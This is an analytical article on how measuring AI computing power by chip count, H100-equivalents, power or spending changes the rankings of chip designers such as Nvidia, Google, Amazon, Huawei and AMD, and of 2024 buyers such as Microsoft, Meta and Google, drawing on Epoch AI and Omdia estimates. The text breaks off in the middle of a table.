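# How the choice of unit changes rankings of AI computing power among firms and countries

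## The units, and how a change of unit can reverse a ranking

AI computing power, or compute, is the capacity of specialised processors to do the arithmetic needed to build AI models (training) and run them to answer requests (inference). These processors, called AI chips or accelerators, include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Analysts and governments treat a firm's or country's compute as a rough gauge of what it can do in AI. They measure it in four main units: number of chips, rated speed, electric power and money.

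A holder's share can differ from one unit to another. According to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open data on AI hardware, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the world's AI computing power, largely because it relies on slower chips (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). When two holders are close, a gap of this size can cause a rank reversal, in which A is ahead of B in one unit and behind in another.

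### Four units and the evidence for them

A chip count treats all chips equally, whatever their speed, but people disagree about what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of its Blackwell GPUs at six million, counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out that the figure is three million if each package counts as one GPU.

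Firms seldom publish chip counts, so most are estimates. For Nvidia and its rival AMD, Epoch AI divides revenue in the company accounts by an estimated average price. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue and a price estimated from the cost of parts and a profit margin. For Huawei, it combines several analysts' counts. The best evidence for Amazon's Trainium2 is the company's statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI had earlier inferred 2.5 million using evidence from Amazon's data centres, so an indirect count can be wrong by a factor of 1.8.

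Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) that a set of chips can perform. Because raw totals are unwieldy, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak rate for 8-bit operations divided by that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of a million TPU v7s, which equal 2.3 million H100e because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. These totals are calculated from chip counts and the makers' specification sheets. Chips rarely reach their rated peak in real work, and for some chips even the rating is uncertain. Published 16-bit figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit figure for the newer 910C, so it assumed roughly twice the 16-bit figure.

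Power can be measured for the chips alone or for the whole data centre. Thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the most electricity a chip can draw continuously, and multiplying it by the number of chips gives the power of the chips alone. Facility power, which covers the whole data centre, is about twice that. Evidence on power often comes from sources other than chip-market data. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e. Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) uses satellite images and public sources to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment for AI.

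Spending can mean the price of the chips or a firm's capital expenditure (capex), which covers all long-lived assets. Capex comes straight from company accounts but includes buildings and much that is unrelated to AI. Chip spending is the number of chips times an estimated price, and the type of price varies by chip. Epoch AI uses what customers pay for Nvidia chips, what Google pays its suppliers for TPUs, and an analyst firm's estimate of what each Trainium2 chip costs Amazon.

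Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e, which would draw over 10 gigawatts before server and building overheads. By then, buyers were spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter on chips.

### Whose chips, and at what date

Rankings also depend on whether they credit a chip to its owner, its user or its host country. SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI, owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but Anthropic has agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100e. A ranking of firms could credit that compute to either company, while a ranking by host country would credit it to the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the compute they use, therefore hardly appear in it, while it credits Google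 with about five million H100e at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI could not say whether Google's own AI laboratory, DeepMind, had more compute than OpenAI at that date, because much of Google's capacity serves cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems.

The same problem arises with countries. In the ownership data, "China" means companies based in the People's Republic and excludes smuggled chips. The import data, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, count chips in the country where they end up, and by that measure 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. Epoch AI's work on smuggling covers hardware physically moved into China, but not capacity that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

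The count also depends on the dates it covers. The installed stock includes everything a holder has accumulated, while a year's purchases include only the latest additions. Those additions currently make up a large share of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the main designers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025, out of roughly 20 million in total, and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips are also sold before they are put to use. If they take one quarter to install, about 16 million of those 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were.

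A list of owners by chips and a list of users by megawatts may disagree for reasons unrelated to the units. Showing that the unit caused a reversal requires comparing the same holders, in the same role, at the same date.

### Totals, shares and weights

One formula covers all four units. Give each type of chip a weight *w*, and let *n* be the number of that type that a holder has. Then:

Total = *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + *n*₃*w*₃ + …

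Share = holder's total ÷ world's total

Every chip has a weight of 1 in a chip count. The weight is the chip's H100e rating for computing power, its TDP for electrical power, and its price for spending. The weights below come from the sales table that Epoch AI published on 28 January 2026. Each value in the H100e column is the table's total H100e for that chip divided by the number of units.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | TDP (watts) | Price (US dollars) |
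|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 | 12,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 | 25,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 | 12,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,200 | 37,000 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,400 | 43,000 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 225 | 2,704 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 | 4,059 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 | 960 | 11,737 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34–0.35 | 400 | 15,000 |
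| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 | 20,000 |

The H100 row also covers the later H200, which has more memory. The prices are approximate because Epoch AI applies one price per chip type to every year, although its own model puts the average price of an H100 or H200 at about $30,700 in 2023 and $25,600 in 2025.

The formula means that a holder's share in any unit equals its share of chips times the ratio of its average weight per chip to the world average. China has 18% of chips and 10% of computing power, so its average chip has about 56% of the world average rating (10 ÷ 18). Growth rates can be split in the same way. According to Epoch AI, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped therefore became about a fifth more powerful.

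### Why no unit is neutral

A change of unit can change a ranking because it changes how much one chip counts relative to another. In the table, the highest weight is 17 times the lowest in H100e, 16 times in price, but only about 6 times in power. A TPU v6e has 93% of an H100's rating, 54% of its power and 16% of its price. The A100 and the H20 have the same power and price, but the A100 is rated twice as fast. Replacing the H100 with another reference chip would not change a ranking, because it would divide everyone's total by the same number. Doubling TDP to allow for facility overheads would not change it either, provided the overhead is the same for everyone.

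Every unit therefore favors some holders over others. A plain count favors holders of many slow chips, since an H20 counts the same as a B300. Power favors holders of inefficient chips, since a megawatt of H20s provides only about 370 H100e, while a megawatt of TPU v6es provides about 2,440. Spending favors whoever pays most per operation. At the table's prices, $1 million buys about 12 H100e as H20s, 40 as H100s and 230 as TPU v6es. Part of that difference is profit. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's relatively high margins leave its GPUs with less performance per dollar than some custom chips, so a ranking by spending counts Nvidia's profit as its customers' computing power.

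H100e avoids those distortions by always using peak 8-bit speed, but that is also a choice. Epoch AI picked 8-bit because the major AI laboratories now use it widely, and argues that another number format would usually change little, since peak speed tends to double when the number of bits halves. But some chips count for more or less relative to others when rated by 16-bit or 4-bit speed, or by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units. The difference can be large. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

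### The condition for a reversal

Suppose A has more chips than B. Write *N* for a holder's number of chips and *m* for its average weight per chip, so that its total is *N* × *m*. B comes out ahead when *N*(B) × *m*(B) is greater than *N*(A) × *m*(A), which rearranges to:

*m*(B) ÷ *m*(A) > *N*(A) ÷ *N*(B)

For the ranking to reverse, B's average chip must be rated higher than A's by a larger factor than A's lead in numbers. No unit can change the order if both hold the same mix of chips, because their averages are then equal, or if A has more of every type. A reversal also requires A's lead in numbers to be modest. Among the chips in the table, a lead of more than 17 to 1 in numbers remains a lead in H100e whatever the mix, because no chip there has more than 17 times the rating of another.

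The H20 is a relative of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down heavily so that it could sell it in China under US export controls. A fleet of 100,000 H20s outnumbers a fleet of 40,000 H100s by 2.5 to 1, but the H100 fleet ranks higher in any unit where one H100 counts for more than 2.5 H20s.

The H20 fleet has 2.5 times as many chips as the H100 fleet, so the H100 fleet leads only in units where one H100 counts for more than 2.5 H20s. An H100 draws 700 watts and an H20 draws 400, a ratio of 1.75, so the H20 fleet leads in power by 40 megawatts to 28. An H100 costs $25,000 and an H20 costs $12,000, a ratio of about 2.1, so the H20 fleet also leads in spending, by $1.2 billion to $1.0 billion. Of the four units, only rated computing power reverses the order. There the ratio is about 6.7, and the H100 fleet leads by 40,000 H100e to 15,000.

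The ranking also depends on the size of the H20 fleet. Against the same 40,000 H100s, a fleet of 50,000 H20s would lead only in chip count. The H20 fleet would need more than 70,000 chips to lead in power, about 83,000 to lead in spending, and about 267,000 to lead in H100e.

The reversal between chip count and H100e holds up under plausible errors in the chip estimates, but the order by megawatts may not. Epoch AI gives most of its chip estimates a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the true number of H20s were higher by that factor and the true number of H100s lower by it, the H20s' lead in numbers would grow to 5.6 to 1, still short of the 6.7 to 1 they would need to match the H100s in computing power. If both errors went the other way, the H20s would still lead in numbers, but only by 1.1 to 1, and they would lose their lead in megawatts.

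The ranking by spending is less certain still, because it could be wrong even if both chip counts are exact. Epoch AI estimates that the average 2025 price was $10,000 to $13,000 for an H20 and $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200. An H100 could therefore cost anywhere from 1.7 to 3.0 times as much as an H20, and the H100 fleet is the more expensive one if that ratio exceeds 2.5.

Errors that two owners share are less likely to change their ranking. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated the holdings of every large Nvidia customer, and their order may well be right even though each figure is wrong. Epoch AI therefore warns that even when two owners' intervals overlap, it may not be plausible that the lower one is really ahead.

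## Chip sales: five chip designers compared in four units

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's sales table lists their output by quarter and model, with the computing power, TDP and price of each batch, so the companies can be ranked in all four units using the same set of chips. These rankings compare suppliers, regardless of who ends up owning the chips.

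### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sold from its data-centre computing revenue. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by its price. In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, or roughly 400,000 chips at about $11,400 each.

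Jensen Huang's figures can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He put shipments outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and, with each package counted once, 3 million chips from the later Blackwell generation (mostly B200s and B300s). The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell gap of 460,000 chips is only 15% of Huang's figure, but at 2.53 H100e each, those chips would add almost 1.2 million H100e, more than AMD's total in the table.

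AMD does not publish its AI chip revenue separately, so Epoch AI estimates what share of AMD's data-centre revenue came from AI chips. The firmest evidence for this estimate is AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

Google's figures take more steps to estimate. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said that custom AI chips made up 65 to 70% of its AI semiconductor revenue, or $8 to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. To convert that revenue into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom's profit margin is around 60% of the selling price, so a TPU that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500.

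Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei combines counts from several analysts. Most of them put 2024 output of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, but they disagree about 2025. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 of the faster 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total has 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis's and, at the table's ratings, about 30% less computing power. Epoch AI's own estimate is 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department gave a far lower figure of 200,000 Ascends of all kinds, though it may cover only chips made entirely within China.

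A wrong chip price affects different units depending on the method. For Nvidia, AMD and Google, Epoch AI starts with revenue and derives the chip count from it. If the price it uses is too high, the count, H100e and power all come out too low, but spending stays about right. For Huawei and Amazon, it starts with the count, so a wrong price distorts only spending.

The 90% intervals also vary in width. The interval for Nvidia's 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 runs from 676,000 to 930,000. The interval for Google's first 51,000 TPU v7s a year later runs from 24,000 to 78,000. Epoch AI calls Huawei's intervals "relatively unprincipled" because they aren't based on a revenue model. Amazon's chip counts have no intervals, and neither do the spending figures for any designer.

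### What the table leaves out

The data for Nvidia and Google begin in 2022 and those for the other three in 2024. Nvidia's A100 first shipped in 2020, so its early sales are missing. Epoch AI expects the gap before 2024 to matter little because it estimates that AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplied less than 10% of production at the start of that year. But in its own data for the first quarter of 2024, the three account for about 25% of the H100e and 32% of the chips. Part of the discrepancy arises because Epoch AI spread Amazon's uncertain annual total evenly over the four quarters. Even so, the missing years probably matter more for chip counts than Epoch AI suggests.

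The data also omit Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Their share of the number of chips could be larger. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, which might bring it close to AMD's 793,000. Most of them are probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed, so Meta would be far behind AMD in H100e.

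Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a Chinese designer. Cambricon sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025, but each chip equals roughly 0.26 H100e, so the total is 35,000 H100e.

### Totals, shares and ranks

The totals below are sums of the quarterly rows in the 28 January 2026 table, with 1.4 million Trainium2s instead of the original 2.5 million.

| Designer | Sales up to | Chips | H100e | Total TDP | Spending |
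|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 26 October 2025 | 9.47M | 11.38M | 7.33 GW | $241B |
| Google | 2 November 2025 | 5.66M | 3.10M | 1.92 GW | $21.5B |
| Amazon | December 2025 | 2.40M | 1.14M | 0.70 GW | $5.6B |
| Huawei | December 2025 | 1.25M | 0.71M | 0.70 GW | $22.0B |
| AMD | September 2025 | 0.79M | 1.02M | 0.62 GW | $10.0B |

Amazon's chip count includes a million older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. Its power and spending figures cover only Trainium2, because the table has no TDP or price for the older chips.

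The next table converts the totals into shares, with each designer's rank in brackets. An equals sign marks totals within 3% of each other.

| Designer | Chips | H100e | Total TDP | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 48% (1) | 66% (1) | 65% (1) | 80% (1) |
| Google | 29% (2) | 18% (2) | 17% (2) | 7.2% (2=) |
| Amazon | 12% (3) | 6.5% (3) | 6.2% (3=) | 1.9% (5) |
| Huawei | 6.4% (4) | 4.1% (5) | 6.2% (3=) | 7.3% (2=) |
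| AMD | 4.1% (5) | 5.9% (4) | 5.5% (5) | 3.3% (4) |

Nvidia ranks first in every unit, but its share ranges from just under half to four-fifths. It has 48% of chips but 66% of computing power because the average Nvidia chip in the table equals 1.20 H100s and the average TPU only 0.55. Its share of electrical power is almost the same as its share of computing power because Nvidia's and Google's chips provide similar computing power per megawatt, about 1,550 and 1,610 H100e. Price accounts for the rest of the rise. The average Nvidia chip costs about $25,400 and the average TPU about $3,800, partly because Google pays a supplier's price for its own design.

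Nvidia's lead over Google is smallest in chip count, at 1.7 to 1. Even if every quarterly Nvidia estimate were at the bottom of its interval and every Google estimate at the top, Nvidia would still lead by 7.9 million chips to 7.7 million.

Huawei's position changes the most with the choice of unit. It ranks last in H100e but is level with Google in spending. Google has 4.5 times as many chips, but the average Ascend costs $17,600, 4.6 times as much as the average TPU, so total spending is almost the same. Google's chips provide more than four times as much total computing power as Huawei's.

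AMD ranks above Huawei only in H100e. Huawei has 1.6 times as many chips, but the average AMD chip equals 1.28 H100s and the average Ascend 0.57, a ratio of 2.3, which is enough to put AMD ahead. The average AMD chip has only 1.4 times the TDP of the average Ascend, so Huawei stays ahead in power. AMD's chips have a lower average price, at about $12,600, so Huawei's lead in spending is larger than its lead in number of chips.

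Amazon falls from third by chips to last by spending because each Trainium2 costs it only about $4,000. Including the older chips would raise its total, but they would have to cost more than $16,000 each for Amazon to match Huawei. It would match AMD if they cost about $4,400 each, so its place behind AMD is less certain.

### Near ties and cut-off dates

Some of these rankings depend on when the data end. Huawei's and Amazon's figures run to the end of 2025, three months longer than AMD's and about two months longer than Nvidia's and Google's. Removing sales after September gives all five the same end date. The amount to remove for Amazon comes from Voronoi's ranking of suppliers in the fourth quarter of 2025, *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which lists 221,000 H100e for Amazon, or about 330,000 Trainium2s.

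| Comparison | Cut-offs as published | All to end of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending: Huawei and Google | $22.0B and $21.5B | $18.3B and $20.1B |
| H100e: Amazon and AMD | 1.14M and 1.02M | 0.91M and 1.02M |
| TDP: Huawei and AMD | 0.70 GW and 0.62 GW | 0.57 GW and 0.62 GW |
| TDP: Amazon and AMD | 0.70 GW and 0.62 GW | 0.54 GW and 0.62 GW |

The order changes in every row, so none of these gaps should count as a real difference in rank. Huawei's spending figure multiplies a disputed chip count by an assumed price, while Google's closely follows Broadcom's accounts. Amazon's power figures are even less reliable. If it has a million older chips, a TDP of just 100 watts each would put it back ahead of Huawei and AMD.

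AMD probably ranks third in H100e, ahead of Amazon. It leads at the end of September, and if the 226,000 H100e that Voronoi attributes to it for the fourth quarter are added, it still leads at the end of December, by 1.24 million to 1.14 million. The number of older Amazon chips is also uncertain, with evidence for anything from 200,000 to 1 million. The low figure would cut Amazon's total to 0.98 million H100e, but Amazon would still rank third by number of chips, with 1.6 million.

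The reversal between Huawei and AMD is more robust. At the end of September, Huawei leads in number of chips, with 1.05 million to AMD's 0.79 million, but AMD leads in H100e, with 1.02 million to Huawei's 0.58 million. Even with the low end of every AMD interval and the high end of every Huawei interval, the two are about level in H100e, with 0.73 million for AMD and 0.74 million for Huawei. This is a severe test because errors in different quarters would partly cancel out.

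Huawei's lead over AMD in number of chips is less certain than AMD's lead in computing power. The same test, applied against Huawei, gives 0.86 million Ascend chips and 1.08 million AMD chips. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 covered all of Huawei's production in 2025, Huawei would trail AMD in both number of chips and computing power, so the ranking would be the same in both units.

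Huawei and Amazon also switch ranks, by a much wider margin. Amazon has more chips and more computing power, but spending on Huawei's chips is almost four times as high. No plausible price for Amazon's older chips would close that gap.

### Older and slower chips

A few slow models account for much of the difference between chip counts and H100e. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, makes up 9% of Nvidia's chips in the table but only 2.5% of its H100e. The H20 is newer but even slower because of export-control limits, and makes up 16% of Nvidia's chips but 2% of its H100e. Google's TPU v5e, a small chip for inference, makes up 42% of TPUs and 15% of their H100e. Amazon's older chips make up 42% of its total and 17% of its H100e. Together these models make up 29% of all the chips in the table and 7% of the computing power.

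Measuring by power or price reduces the weight of slow chips less than measuring in H100e does. The TPU v5e still accounts for 28% of Google's total TDP and 30% of its spending.

Many of the older chips may no longer be in use. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but it does not model retirements. If chips lasted three years, about 600,000 Nvidia chips sold up to September 2022 would be excluded. That is 6% of Nvidia's chip count but less than 2% of its H100e.

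A harsher test excludes all chips sold before 2024. This removes 22% of Nvidia's chips and 12% of its H100e, and 20% of Google's chips and 7% of its H100e. No rank changes in either unit, though Nvidia's share falls to 45% of chips and 64% of H100e. The near tie in spending between Google and Huawei shifts in Huawei's favour, because the test removes about $3 billion of spending on Google's chips and none on Huawei's.

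In the full table, the average AMD chip has a higher rating than the average Nvidia chip because AMD's older chips are missing from the data. When sales for all five designers are counted from the start of 2024, Nvidia's average is 1.35 H100e and AMD's is 1.28.

Retiring old chips has had little effect on total computing power because sales have grown so fast. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's older generations tend to supply less than half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. Quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, but have grown far more slowly since. If growth slows further, chips nearing retirement will make up a larger share of the total, and assumptions about how long chips last will matter more.

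### How revisions moved Amazon and Google

The largest correction to the table is the cut in the Trainium2 count, which Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates to 23 March 2026. The original estimate, in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), started from two data-centre sites in Indiana and Mississippi that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that the sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2s. You et al. inferred that this was about half of all Trainium2s, because Anthropic was by far the largest user of the chip and Amazon's revenue from renting it out had risen 150% in a quarter as the sites came into service. That gave a total of 2 to 3 million.

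They also had a forecast from the bank Morgan Stanley, which used chip-packaging capacity to predict production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s in 2025, but they judged it too low. Amazon's own figure was outside their range and close to the bank's. The two sites had fewer chips than they had thought. Epoch AI later estimated the number at about 1 million, nearly three-quarters of the total.

The effect of the correction on Amazon's position was about as large as that of a change of unit:

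| Amazon's total | With 2.5M Trainium2s | With 1.4M Trainium2s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.5M | 2.4M |
| H100e | 1.88M | 1.14M |
| Total TDP | 1.25 GW | 0.70 GW |
| Spending | $10.0B | $5.6B |

The correction lowered Amazon's share of H100e from about 10% to 6.5%. In the corrected data, it has 12% of chips but 6.5% of H100e. Before the correction, Amazon was clearly third in computing power and TDP, and level with AMD in spending. Afterwards, it was nearly tied for third in computing power and TDP, and last in spending.

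On 29 January 2026 Epoch AI announced that its TPU estimates now assumed faster switches from one generation to the next, based on expert advice. The revision raised its estimate of Google's computing power by 36%, but its estimates of Google's chip count and spending by only 5% and 3%. The totals above include this change. Without it, Google would have about 2.3 million H100e instead of 3.1 million, and would still be second. Google's chip count is more certain than its H100e total, which depends heavily on the mix of TPU models. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes that mix.

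Epoch AI last updated the dataset on 24 November 2026, and newer sales are changing Google's position in particular. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is 14% of the number Google bought in the three years to November 2025, but those 800,000 chips have 64% as much computing power as the earlier purchases when measured in H100e. The average TPU shipped that quarter equals about 2.5 H100s, the same as Nvidia's B200.

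Google may eventually pass Nvidia in number of chips, according to an analyst's forecast reported in Shilov (2026), *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. Such a lead would have meant little in H100e with the older TPUs, but with the newer ones the ranking by computing power will depend on how fast Nvidia's next chips are. Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter ending in July 2026 did not yet include the first of these, the Rubin generation.

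## Purchase counts: who bought the most chips in 2024

The most widely reported estimates of who bought AI chips in 2024 came from Omdia, a technology research firm. The Financial Times published them that December. By these estimates, Microsoft bought far more of Nvidia's Hopper chips than any other company. Omdia also estimated how many AMD chips the large US firms bought and how many chips of their own design they deployed. With those included, Microsoft's total for 2024 is lower than Google's, Meta's or Amazon's.

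### How Omdia made its estimates

According to Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*, Omdia analysed each company's capital expenditure, server shipments, and information from vendors and sales channels. For Google's TPUs, it used Broadcom's accounts, and its *Demand for Google's TPU chips accelerates challenging NVIDIA's dominance* (2024) starts from Broadcom's target of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year. Broadcom also works on Meta's chips, so an error in dividing its revenue between customers would affect the figures for both Google and Meta.

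Nvidia declined to comment on the estimates, according to Confino's *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (2024). But three months later, Nvidia (2025) reported on a conference slide that it had sold 1.3 million Hopper chips to the top four US cloud providers in 2024. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) lists the providers in Nvidia's corresponding Blackwell figure as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025) confirms that Meta was not included. Omdia's estimates for the same four companies total 975,000, a quarter less than Nvidia's figure.

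Omdia's ranking is better supported than its totals. Epoch AI compares it with estimates by Bloomberg analysts, who ranked the companies in the same order, attributing 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Alphabet (Google's parent). But an earlier Bloomberg estimate had Alphabet ahead of Amazon, so the order of those two is uncertain.

### Nvidia chips alone

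The table gives Omdia's Hopper counts and converts them to H100e, assuming that every chip ByteDance and Tencent bought was an H20. The figure for Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla comes from Data Center Dynamics, and the figure for Oracle comes from Epoch AI.

| Buyer | Hopper chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | 230,000 | 35,000 |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 35,000 |
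| Meta | 224,000 | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 125,000 |

ByteDance and Tencent fall from joint second to joint last. Some press reports did not distinguish between the chip models. TMTPost's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) described the two firms' purchases as H100s and H200s, but heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* reported that they bought the H20 and another export-compliant model, the H800. The H800 has the same H100e rating as the H100, so the firms' H100e totals depend on how many of their chips were H800s.

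Most of ByteDance's and Tencent's 460,000 chips were probably H20s. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, and Epoch AI's sales table lists no H800 sales after that year. It lists 963,000 H20s for 2024, so the two firms would have bought just under half of them if all their chips were H20s. Either firm would need 46% of its Hoppers to be H800s to match Oracle. The H20 is better at inference than its H100e rating suggests, but each one would have to count as more than half an H100 to put ByteDance or Tencent above Oracle.

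The two Chinese firms lead Meta by only 6,000 chips, or less than 3%, which is far smaller than the error in the data. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. It never confirmed whether it did, but that number would have put it well ahead of both firms.

### Adding AMD's chips

Omdia estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips and Microsoft bought 96,000. Including these chips raises Meta's total to 397,000 GPUs and Microsoft's to 581,000, and moves Meta clearly into second place. BTW Media reports that AMD supplied 43% of Meta's GPUs and one in six of Microsoft's.

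The AMD counts fit the sales data fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold 325,000 MI300X chips, the main model in the MI300 family, in 2024, and Meta's and Microsoft's AMD purchases together equal 83% of that number. Counting each AMD chip as 1.32 H100e raises Meta's total to 452,000 H100e and Microsoft's to 612,000. Microsoft bought more than twice as many Hoppers as Meta, but only 1.35 times as much computing power once AMD's chips are included.

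### Adding the firms' own chips

Omdia counted deployments rather than purchases for Google's TPUs, Amazon's chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) and Microsoft's Maia, because the firms don't buy these chips on an open market.

| Firm | Nvidia Hopper | AMD MI300 | Own chips | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 224,000 | 173,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.90M |
| Google | 169,000 | – | 1,500,000 | 1.67M |
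| Amazon | 196,000 | – | 1,300,000 | 1.50M |
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 96,000 | 200,000 | 0.78M |

Adding the firms' own chips to the count moves Microsoft, which bought the most Hoppers, from first to last of the four and Google from last to second. These chips make up about 90% of Google's total and 26% of Microsoft's, so the order depends almost entirely on how many of them there are and on the decision to count each one the same as a Hopper.

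### Converting the totals to H100e

Converting these totals requires a weight for each firm's own chips:

- **Google:** 0.33 H100e per TPU, the average of Epoch AI's estimated production in 2024. Two-thirds of those chips were the slow TPU v5e.
- **Meta:** 0.18 H100e per MTIA, assuming that all were second-generation chips. Data Center Dynamics gives their 8-bit rating as 354 trillion operations per second, against about 1,980 trillion for an H100.
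- **Amazon:** 0.30 H100e per chip on average, assuming 300,000 Trainium2s at 0.67 and a million older chips at 0.19.
- **Microsoft:** anything from 0 to 1 H100e per Maia. There is little public information on Maia, but heise online reports that all four firms' own chips were slower than Hoppers.

| Firm | All chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.90M | 721,000 |
| Google | 1.67M | 669,000 |
| Amazon | 1.50M | 590,000 |
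| Microsoft | 0.78M | 612,000–812,000 |

The four firms are much closer in computing power than in number of chips. Meta has 2.4 times as many chips as Microsoft, but no firm has more than about 1.4 times as much computing power as another. Microsoft rises from last in number of chips to third in computing power even if its Maia chips are counted as zero. It passes Google if each Maia provides more than 0.29 H100e, and Meta if each provides more than 0.55.

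Google and Microsoft are too close to rank, and several plausible corrections would change their order:

- **More TPUs:** Epoch AI estimates that Google bought 2.19 million TPUs in 2024, not 1.5 million. That would raise Google to 897,000 H100e, above Microsoft's highest figure.
- **More Hoppers:** Raising both firms' Hopper counts by a third, to match Nvidia's total for the cloud providers, would put Microsoft ahead by at least 773,000 H100e to 725,000.
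- **Blackwell chips:** Omdia's Hopper ranking leaves out the first Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 201,000 of them in late 2024, which is 5% of its chips that year but 15% of its H100e. If Microsoft and Google bought them in proportion to their shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (21% and 8%), Microsoft would gain about 107,000 H100e and Google 41,000. The true effect may be smaller, since the research firm TrendForce reported only limited Blackwell shipments in that quarter.

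TPU counts also vary widely between analysts. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* reports an estimate by another research firm, TechInsights, that Google shipped 2 million TPUs in 2023, while Epoch AI's table has about 1 million. Whether Google matches Microsoft in H100e also depends on the mix of TPU models. With 1.5 million TPUs, Google would need an average of 0.30 H100e per TPU to match Microsoft if Maias are excluded, and 0.43 if each Maia equalled an H100. A TPU v5e is rated at 0.20 H100e and the larger v5p at 0.46. Epoch AI increased the v5p's share of 2024 production when it revised its TPU estimates in January 2026.

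The two firms differ more clearly in power and spending. The next table applies the TDPs and prices in Epoch AI's sales table to Omdia's counts. It leaves out Maia because its TDP and price are unknown.

| Unit | Google | Microsoft without Maia |
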